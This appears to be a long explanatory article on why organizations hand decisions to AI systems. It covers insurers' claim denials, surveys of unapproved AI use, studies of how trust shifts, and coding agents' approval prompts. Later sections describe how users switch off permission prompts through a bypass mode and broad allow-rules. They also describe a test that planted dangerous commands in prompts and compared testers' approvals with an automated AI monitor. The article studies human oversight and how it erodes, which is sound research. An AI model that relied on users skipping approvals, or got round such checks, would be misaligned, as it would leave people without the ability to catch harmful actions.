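# User demand and the growth of AI decision-making in organizations

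## What delegation to AI means and who can drive it

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision, or letting its recommendation stand without real review. Insurers, employers, hospitals, government agencies and armies all do this to some extent. Many of them first brought in a system to help their staff, and some years later the system was deciding cases that the staff used to decide.

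Explanations of this growth differ. Users may be driving it, because the people and organizations with AI systems keep wanting more from them. The pressure may instead come from the companies that sell the systems. Or the systems may have improved, and people sensibly responded by delegating more to them.

People can delegate work to an AI without delegating the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that users often wanted the AI to do large parts of a task while they kept authority at the important points. For example, a clerk who has an AI draft a letter, then reads and corrects it, has delegated the typing and some of the thinking but still decides what goes out.

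### Four stages in a claims office

A health insurer where ten reviewers decide which claims to pay might delegate those decisions to an AI system in stages. At first the system only sorts claims into routine and unusual ones, and a reviewer reads and decides each one. Later it recommends paying or refusing each claim, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation. Then it decides subject to a veto, so its decision takes effect at the end of the day unless a reviewer objects. Finally it decides alone, and the reviewers see monthly totals.

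Researchers have drawn up many ladders like this one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to ladders in general because they make every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, when a surgical robot, for example, can give a surgeon finer control than before. His objection is fair if the ladder measures how much work the machine does, but the claims office's stages measure only who decides.

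An AI system can move from recommending to deciding subject to a veto without anyone formally changing the rules. Suppose an office requires a reviewer to approve every recommendation. In January the reviewers read each file, but by June they read only the summary and click "approve". The rule is the same, but a recommendation now takes effect unless somebody happens to object, and if nobody ever objects, the system is close to deciding alone.

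Something similar happened at the American insurer Cigna, though there the managers designed the arrangement. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that a Cigna system called PxDx used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and treatments that weren't on the company's accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and the refusal letters did carry a doctor's signature. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge let part of a proposed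 class action go ahead in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows the two sides still taking depositions that August.

Lawmakers and courts have started to consider whether the person who signs off on a decision has any real influence over it. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, tests whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The EU's highest court reasoned similarly about credit scores in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21*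 (2023). The German credit agency SCHUFA supplied the scores and banks made the loans. The court nonetheless treated the score as the decision, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, because the referring German court had described a low score as leading to refusal "in almost all cases".

All this makes delegation hard to count, and an organization's own label is weak evidence of which stage it has reached. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, and that many organizations classify their systems as "decision support". The ICO infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. But when it looked at recruitment, it found that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were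 making them.

### Staff, managers and sellers

Pressure to delegate more to AI can come from three places. Staff demand comes from the people who do the work, as when a reviewer with a backlog starts pasting claims into a chatbot. Management demand comes from the people who run the organization. It includes orders, such as the head of claims telling every reviewer to use the system. Vendor push is expansion that the seller causes through marketing, free trials, bundling or changed default settings, such as an update that switches on automatic approval for small claims.

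From here on, "user demand" covers demand from both staff and managers, which makes the claim that users drive delegation to AI ambiguous. If an insurer's head of claims orders reviewers to use AI, that counts against the claim when "users" means the reviewers, but supports it when the user is the insurer. Under the second meaning, almost no case in which a customer bought willingly could count against the claim. Demand from staff and demand from managers therefore need separate evidence.

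At Cigna, the demand came from management. The company brought in Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to find savings, and his team built the list. In 2014 officials considered adding a nerve test to it. A company presentation estimated that this would mean refusing more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million. The presentation also warned of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. Two of its former doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients. The account mentions no outside seller and gives little sign that the doctors had asked for the system.

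Three kinds of evidence help to tell the pressures apart, and none is airtight.

- Use before purchase points to staff. If reviewers were using their own accounts months before the insurer signed a contract, managers did not start it. A free consumer version is also a form of marketing, though, so the seller may have had a hand in it.
- Use against the rules points to staff more strongly. The exception is a reviewer who breaks the rule to meet a quota, and who is really passing on pressure from above.
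- A customer asking for more than the seller offers counts against vendor push. The ICO noted that many developers of recruitment tools did not design or market them to make decisions, and that employers used them that way regardless. This cannot separate staff from managers. For that one has to know who made the request.

Growth that begins the week a default setting changes, with no request on file, points to the seller.

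Staff demand also has limits. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of software developers, 10% accepted an AI that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, and 16% accepted full automation. Most were happy for AI to do the work but wanted to make the decisions themselves.

### Workload, competition and trust creep

Knowing who pushed does not explain why they pushed. Three drivers come up repeatedly, and small numbers show how each one works.

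If each of the ten reviewers has six hours a day for reading files, the office has 3,600 minutes of reading time. That allows 30 minutes per claim at 120 claims a day, but only 3 minutes at 1,200. Restoring the half hour would take 100 reviewers, and few managers will pay for that. Muney told ProPublica that having doctors manually review each rejection would mean hiring many more of them.

AI can create more work than people can handle, as well as relieve them of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this inside the companies that build AI, where software agents now do much of the research. The agents produce so much that human reviewers must either approve it with little scrutiny or hand the review to more agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

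Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms of it. In an error of omission, a reviewer misses a forged invoice because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the system's recommendation to refuse a valid claim, even though a doctor's letter in the file supports the claim. It is unclear whether having less time per file makes this bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less.

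The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A reviewer has a good reason to accept a suggestion if they have only three minutes and can accept it with a click but must write a paragraph to overrule it.

Competition works on managers more than on staff. Suppose two insurers each choose whether to keep human review or drop it, and that their yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows (the figures are invented):

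| | Insurer B keeps review | Insurer B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer A keeps review** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| **Insurer A drops review** | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

If only one insurer drops review, it saves on salaries, cuts its prices and takes customers from the other. A does better by dropping review whether B keeps it (A earns 7 instead of 5) or drops it (3 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop it. Neither gains customers, both pay for the extra mistakes, and each earns 3 instead of the 5 it would have earned if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

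The result depends on the payoffs. If lawsuits and angry customers cost any insurer without review another 3 million, the 7 becomes 4 and the 3 becomes 0, and keeping review is the better choice whatever the rival does. Managers may also misjudge their payoffs. *When Task Structure Is Ignored*, a simulation of firms under pressure from boards and markets to adopt AI, found that the benefit often peaked at a moderate level of delegation. Firms that delegated faster than they prepared built up hidden risk and then clamped down. Although this finding comes from a model and not from real firms, it is a reason to doubt that the firm that delegates most always wins. Pistillo and colleagues see competition pushing AI companies toward delegating everything, but report that people there still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

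The remaining driver is trust creep, the gradual loosening of review after a run of results in which nobody noticed an error. If the system gets 1 claim in 100 wrong, the chance that it makes no errors in 50 claims is about 60% (0.99^50), so a careful reviewer will probably find nothing wrong in the first 50 files and may well relax. Yet if the system handles 1,200 claims a day, it will make about 12 mistakes daily.

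The problem gets worse if the reviewer starts reading only one file in ten and approves the rest unread, while the office counts every approval as a success. The office will then notice an error in only about 1 claim in 1,000, and the chance of 50 claims in a row with no noticed error rises to 95%. The system's record improves even though the system hasn't, because the reviewer is reading fewer files, and the better record then becomes a reason to read even fewer. Approval doesn't guarantee success in other work either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers end up keeping only 52% of AI suggestions.

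Knowing the technology well doesn't stop people from relying on it too much. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested its Autopilot driving system and wrote in an email of getting "so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls, Kahn and colleagues recount.

### When the system really is better

People may delegate more because the systems have improved. This is a serious alternative explanation, since AI capabilities have been growing very fast and an office is right to trust a system with a 0.1% error rate more than one with a 5% error rate. If the reviewers stopped reading because they no longer found any errors, no special pressure is needed to explain why they stopped.

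*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can be required to ask for approval before each step, while a weak one can run unsupervised on a simple job. Cigna's PxDx shows that an organization can delegate heavily to a weak system. It was a matching list, more than a decade old when ProPublica wrote about it, and Cigna used it to refuse hundreds of thousands of claims.

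If improvement in AI is the cause, delegation should grow after someone has measured the system on the specific task and shrink when the results get worse, whereas if workload is the cause, delegation should grow with the backlog, whatever the error rate. These explanations are hard to tell apart because many organizations never measured the system's performance, or measured it by counting approvals.

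### What a checkpoint can do

A checkpoint is a rule, review, approval, contract term or technical limit that an organization must pass before it delegates more, or that an AI output must pass before it takes effect. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, includes a strict checkpoint. A system new to a type of task starts as "unproven" and can gain autonomy only on evidence gathered at lower levels of autonomy. This rule is directly relevant to the rival explanation because it ties delegation to performance. It works only if people actually checked the system's work at the lower levels.

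Suppose the claims office must have a doctor open the patient's file before it refuses a claim. The rule may stop expansion. Muney said that before PxDx, a proper review cost more than many small claims were worth, so Cigna paid them. The rule may instead delay expansion, if the office spends a year persuading the regulator to drop it. It may also cause displacement, in which the same use continues through another tool, supplier or office, as when the insurer sends its small claims to a contractor whose software refuses them. Or it may change nothing, if doctors open each file for a second and sign. It takes years of observation to distinguish a stop from a delay. Displacement looks like success to anyone who checks only the original office, so detecting it requires looking outside the organization that the rule covers.

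Several questions apply to any organization that has handed decisions to an AI system. Did the staff, the managers or the seller ask for it? What did the organization delegate first, and what came next? Did delegation expand because of workload, competition or trust creep, or because the system had measurably improved at the task? Which checkpoint, if any, slowed the expansion, and did the same use then appear somewhere else?

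## Surveys and workplace studies of who starts using AI and how trust changes

Many office workers use AI tools that their employer has not approved, which security companies call "shadow AI". Shadow AI is an obvious place to look for staff demand, because these workers did not wait for their employer to buy a tool or give permission. Several surveys have tried to measure it, most of them for companies with a commercial interest in the results.

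### How many people use unapproved tools

BlackFog, a cybersecurity company, surveyed 2,000 employees at British and American companies with more than 500 staff. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), 49% said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet deadlines, and 21% believed their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work got done. If that 21% are right, some of the demand comes from their managers, who want the extra output and leave staff to take the risk.

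The computer maker Lenovo found less shadow AI in a survey of 6,000 full-time employees at large organizations around the world, part of its 2026 research series. Between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Lenovo and BlackFog asked about slightly different things. In BlackFog's survey, 34% used the free version of a tool that their company had approved, and it isn't clear whether that counts as shadow AI. Some employees can't say whether their own use counts, because they don't know whether the tool is approved. This was true of about 14% of employees in a survey by the technology company TrustedTech, as Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports.

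*The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a widely quoted finding from Project NANDA, a research project at MIT, that workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. These are shares of companies, so the 90% can be true even if few workers use AI. For example, if 1 worker in 20 uses a personal chatbot, the chance that a company of 50 has at least one such worker is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

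NANDA's sample was also selective. The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. Makridis (2026) points out in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that they conducted the survey at industry conferences. The researchers warned that their figures for successful deployment were only a rough indication.

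The sponsors have an interest in the results. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company. Lenovo sells devices, and its report recommends a standard AI interface across a company's devices. The numbers may still be accurate, but the sponsors' interest is a reason to compare them with data collected for other purposes.

Makridis used data from a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. By early 2026, 27% used AI at least several times a week and another 21% used it occasionally. In BlackFog's survey, 86% used it at least weekly. Part of the difference comes from who was surveyed, since Gallup's panel includes hotel and restaurant workers, only about 15% of whom were frequent users. Still, BlackFog's 49% figure can't apply to American workers in general if only about half of them use AI even occasionally.

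### Using a tool and delegating a decision

None of these figures measures whether people delegate decisions to AI. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 articles, separates acceptance (being willing to use AI), adoption (deciding to bring it in) and usage (how often people use it). The surveys of shadow AI measure usage. A claims reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a medical term counts as a user, as does one who delegates the decision by pasting in the whole file and copying out the verdict.

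The research group Epoch AI separates tasks in which AI helps with part of the work from tasks in which it does most or all of it. Workers reported that 37% of the tasks with partial help took less time, compared with 53% of the tasks that AI mostly did. Epoch AI notes that workers may hand over more of a task when they are trying to save time, which would fit the idea that workload drives AI use. Another possible explanation is that AI is good at the tasks people hand over. Even when AI does most of the work, a person may still make the decision, as when a clerk corrects an AI's letter before sending it.

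When NANDA's researchers asked users what they preferred, 70% chose AI for drafting emails and 65% chose it for basic analysis, but 90% chose a human for "mission-critical work". People who have adopted AI enthusiastically may therefore still want to make the important decisions themselves.

### Senior people break the rules most

TrustedTech found that 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, against 31% of the employees below them. One might expect the opposite if this shadow AI came from staff demand. BlackFog found a similar gap in attitudes, with 69% of presidents and top executives thinking speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles. Senior leaders also use AI more in general. In the Gallup panel, just over 40% of them were frequent users, about twice the share among employees who manage nobody.

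This weakens evidence that otherwise looks strong. Using AI against the rules suggests staff demand when the people doing it have no say in the rules, but a finance director who breaks a rule on AI may have helped write it and can probably change it.

This demand is hard to classify. A director who drafts a report with a personal chatbot account is doing their own work, much like any other employee. Once the director expects the whole department to produce reports at that speed, the demand becomes management demand. The surveys count the director as a user in both cases.

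Executives are also inconsistent about the rules. The software company WalkMe, a subsidiary of SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries for its 2026 report. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 78% of the executives wanted to discipline people for shadow AI, while 62% said its risks were overstated compared with the risk of not using AI. Only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy, and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved, which makes rules about approved tools a weak checkpoint.

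### Encouragement, orders and competitors

Employers seem to affect how much their staff use AI. In the Gallup data, employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after Makridis adjusted for demographics and workplace practices. This was the strongest correlate he found. Employees whose managers gave regular feedback were more likely to see a clear strategy, and he infers that employees learn the strategy more from their managers' daily behavior than from official announcements.

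A clear strategy may lead people to use AI, but frequent users may also be more likely to read the strategy. Makridis works for Gallup, which sells workplace surveys and management advice, so a finding that managers matter suits his employer's business. A "clear strategy" could also mean an order, a training course or just a list of approved tools.

He also found that frequent use without a clear strategy was linked to more burnout. The link was larger among people who had changed jobs, at 0.27 standard deviations, and a clear strategy offset most of it. Workload could explain some of this, since people with too much to do may both burn out and turn to AI. In that case, heavy AI use would reflect pressure as much as enthusiasm.

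An order to use AI is the clearest form of management demand, and staff ignoring it would be one sign that they don't share that demand. WalkMe found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33% hadn't used AI at all. The headline of Lichtenberg's article combines these groups and says that 80% "outright refuse adoption mandates", but the survey doesn't support that claim. Someone who did one task by hand last month may have used AI for many others. WalkMe's report says that the people who had never used AI were not resisting it but had received little training or support from their employers. The survey figures also don't show how many workers had been ordered to use AI.

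In the same survey, only 9% of workers trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61% of executives. This result comes closer to measuring delegation than any count of chatbot users, and it suggests that executives are more likely than workers to push for handing important decisions to AI. WalkMe, the survey's sponsor, sells software that helps companies get their staff to use other software, so a large gap between executives and workers is good for its business. But the sponsor's influence would have to be very large to create the whole 52-point gap.

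The surveys give only hints about whether executives adopt AI because their competitors do. The 62% who thought that not using AI was the greater risk may have had competitors in mind, or costs. The simulation in *When Task Structure Is Ignored* assumes pressure from boards and markets, so it can't show that real executives respond to it. To show copying, a study would need to find companies that adopted AI soon after a rival did, and then rule out that both were responding to the same new product.

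A blog post by Buteau summarizes a Harvard Business School working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning on 199 startup founders. Whether the founders adopted AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate work as on what they believed the models could do. This counts against the idea that managers hand over work once a system is good enough.

### From occasional to frequent use

Most of the growth in AI use in the Gallup panel since 2024 came from people who already used AI. The share of employees who used it frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to 27% in early 2026, mainly because occasional users became frequent ones. By mid-2025, one in three occasional users was becoming a frequent user between surveys.

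So recent growth depends more on what happens after first use than on who starts. Occasional users may have come to trust AI, but the tools also improved quickly over these years, and employers announced AI strategies. Surveys of how often people use AI can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers need to follow the same people's decisions and see what they respond to.

### How 875 store managers divided

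A longitudinal study of 875 store managers examined how each manager's willingness to delegate tasks to an AI system changed with experience. Because willingness can't be observed directly, the researchers used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a hidden condition from a series of visible actions.

The model assumes that each manager is in one of a few states at any time, such as high or low willingness. Each state makes some choices more likely than others, and a manager may change states from one period to the next. The chance of changing depends on the manager's current state and any other influences the researchers include. The researchers fit the model to the record of choices to estimate which state each manager was probably in and how often managers changed states.

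To illustrate the inference with invented numbers, suppose managers with high willingness accept the AI's stock order in 90% of weeks, those with low willingness accept it in 30%, and half of the managers are in each state. The probability of accepting three weeks in a row is 0.9³ = 0.729 for a manager with high willingness and 0.3³ = 0.027 for one with low willingness. A manager who does so therefore has a 96% chance of having high willingness, if we ignore changes of state during those weeks. A refusal in the fourth week lowers this to 79%. Under the model, one refusal therefore doesn't indicate a change of mind, but several in a row would.

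The researchers found a feedback loop in which managers' appraisals of the AI's performance changed their willingness to delegate to it, and that willingness in turn affected how they judged its ability. Over time, the managers tended to divide into those who recognized what the AI could do and worked with it more and more, and those who reduced its role.

One possible reason a loop like this would widen differences between people is that those who delegate little also learn little. Suppose the AI gets 80% of orders right. A manager who delegates ten orders has only about a 3% chance of seeing half or more of them go wrong, but a manager who delegates two has a 36% chance. The cautious manager is much more likely to decide that the AI is unreliable and stop using it, and then sees no new results that could correct that impression.

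Managers who were highly willing to delegate also tended to outperform the others. This somewhat supports the view that people delegate more because the system is good, but it doesn't prove it, because better managers may also learn new tools faster, and some stores may have sales that are easier to predict.

The study counts against the simple claim that users always want more AI, because many of these people wanted less, even though they all had the same job. The case also differs from trust creep, which depends on nobody noticing the errors. A store manager who orders too much milk will find out within days, whereas a claims reviewer who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about it.

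### Trust that carries over to other tasks

Experiments can show more precisely how people revise their trust, though in artificial conditions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use what looked like a single AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers in advance to fix its accuracy on each type of task. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted the AI's output or acted independently.

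The participants carried some of their trust in the AI from one type of task to the next. When someone finished one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A perfectly rational user would start afresh each time, since a system can be good at grammar and bad at travel.

The participants also learned slowly. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone starts out believing the AI is 70% accurate, and gives that belief as much weight as if they had seen 7 correct answers and 3 wrong ones. They then see the AI get 4 out of 10 right. By Bayes' rule, their new estimate should be 11 out of 20, or 55%. Moving only half as far would leave them at 62.5%.

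People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they accepted its answers. In an office, a good record on easy work can therefore lead people to rely on a system for harder work that nobody has tested it on, even if no seller pushes for this and the system hasn't improved. A reviewer who has seen an AI write a hundred good letters may trust it too much when it starts recommending refusals, and may then be slow to lose that trust.

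Biswas and colleagues also cite earlier research on the opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors, even though it performed better than they did. The two findings are compatible if people are put off only by the errors they see.

MIT News reports that researchers running an experiment on judging news classed one-fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. About a quarter of all participants felt they were getting better at the task while their performance got worse. If office workers are similar, asking them whether they still check the AI's work properly won't reveal much.

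People can also use AI more without trusting it more. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Huemmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) followed a small group in an academic setting for six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, but participants reported declining confidence in their ability to verify its answers. They relied on it most for difficult tasks, although their accuracy on complex ones was only 48%. This looks more like people using a tool whose answers they can't check than like trust creep.

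### When willingness falls

The podcast network WRKdefined describes a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months and found that they became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it. The decline was pronounced for personal activities, but willingness stayed fairly stable for professional writing.

WRKdefined doesn't name the study, but its description closely matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute. The panel covers both delegating tasks to AI and disclosing information to it (IWM, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*). It ran from September 2024 to July 2025, and its first round had 1,007 American participants, about three-quarters of them AI users (Henestrosa, 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*).

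In the panel's first round, Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen* asked participants how much help they would want from AI with eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional. People who found AI trustworthy or humanlike were willing to delegate more, but those who thought it intelligent were not. The opposite pattern would be expected if perceived ability drove willingness to delegate.

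Panels like this lose participants over time. By the sixth round, Henestrosa counts only 514 remaining, and Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, counts 434. If the people who liked AI most left first, average willingness would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Ehrhardt reduces this problem by comparing each person with their own average when testing whether a change in trust comes before a change in delegation.

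*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), by contrast, cites longitudinal studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved. It also warns that what people say they would delegate may differ from what they do in the moment. That caution applies to the American panel and to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, whose participants judged hypothetical tasks. The panel also ended in July 2025, and AI systems have since become far more capable.

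### Drafting an email and sending it

Differences between tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent that organizes university seminars by emailing speakers, following up and assigning dates. Ten people used it in a simulation for an hour a day on two consecutive days and rated how comfortable they were leaving various tasks to it.

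On a scale of 1 to 7, comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. Comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3, still below the starting level for drafting alone. Comfort with sending hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant wanted to double-check these emails because the agent's plan and rules usually didn't cover them. Long and colleagues suggest that such emails require judgment about what information is missing, which is hard to write down as a rule.

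Another participant described intervening at first, then stepping back once the agent had shown it could do the job consistently. Stepping back is sensible if the person had checked the emails that make up the agent's record. A third relied on a feature that paused the agent when it met a situation its rules didn't cover, and so now only skimmed the rest.

Here a checkpoint made people more willing to delegate because they felt safe enough to stop looking. Their actual safety depends on how well the flagging works. In a separate test on 100 messages, the best version classified 93% correctly. The other 7% were false alarms or missed problems, and someone who only skims is likely to overlook the missed problems.

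The participants were ten students and other young people from one university who all used AI daily, so they can't represent office workers, and two days is a short time. Long and colleagues also tried the agent on three real events, for 4 to 12 days each. The two organizers found it saved work, but they kept the right to approve every action.

People often delegate more to AI after they first use it, but not always, and averages can hide the increase. If half of a chain's store managers go from delegating 50% of their orders to 80%, and the other half drop from 50% to 20%, the average stays at 50%, and a survey that reported only the average would show no change. Records of each person's decisions would show the split, and the companies that make AI coding tools have such records for software developers.

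## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks on a person's computer. It reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. A chatbot can also write code, but the person has to copy it into place and run it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code and has published detailed data on how people use it.

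A developer might type "fix the bug that charges some customers twice". The agent might then search for the payment code, change three files, run the tests, and change a file again after one test fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. In those sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

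At an approval prompt, a coding agent pauses, shows the action it is about to take and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, access the network or run shell commands. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing a folder to wiping a disk. Users can reduce the number of prompts by clicking "don't ask again", writing a rule that allows certain commands in advance, or starting a session in a "bypass" mode that skips nearly all prompts.

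In manual mode, the agent only recommends each action, and the user accepts or rejects it, as the reviewer does with the claims system. With the prompts off, the agent acts immediately, and the user can only interrupt. Interrupting works as a veto if the user is watching, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code still asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to switch the prompts off.

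Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop), and more experienced users in about 9%. In a typical session of four turns, that would raise the chance of at least one interruption from about 19% to 31%.

The longest turns also grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Most turns hardly changed in length, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many of them were new.

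This growth was smooth across model releases. If better models were the only cause, we would expect a jump with each release, so Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and attempting bigger tasks. The smooth growth is some evidence that better models aren't the only reason people delegate more, but it isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic also improves the product between releases and users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do.

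Data from Anthropic's staff fit better with the explanation that the agent improved. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company may not be typical users.

### Trust creep or better supervision

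These figures could reflect trust creep, which in this case ends with users turning the prompts off. Or users may have found a more sensible way to supervise a better tool, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation because interruptions rise along with automatic approval.

The interruptions show that users were watching, but not always for mistakes. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interrupted because they had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input, but even they let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

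The comparison also leaves out developers who stopped using the agent. If cautious developers stopped early, much as some of the 875 store managers cut back, part of the rise in automatic approval comes from their leaving.

Researchers outside Anthropic found evidence for both readings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about several companies' agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

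The same people were still supervising, though. About three-quarters of those surveyed reviewed the agent's changes themselves, and a similar share looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. More than 60% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This would be sensible supervision if people can still spot a dangerous request after clicking through all the routine ones.

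### 97% of prompts approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of these plans, so they were willing to say no. A plan comes once per task and deals with what the user wants done, whereas an approval prompt often shows a single technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Still, people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap between 39% and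 3% exaggerates how much more carefully users review plans.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. At some point, 62% had used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes both people who once silenced a prompt for a shell command and people who work with no prompts at all.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

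Users who turned off the approval prompts were overriding the seller's default, which is good evidence of user demand. They had some warning of the risk, since one way to turn the prompts off was a setting that Anthropic had named "dangerously-skip-permissions". The evidence doesn't show how much of that demand began with managers and their deadlines.

Automatic approval carries a real risk, though nobody knows how large it is. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompts hadn't made clear what the command would do. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval causes harm.

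### The test with planted commands

Anthropic tested permission prompts directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behavior the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

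Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a second AI model to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

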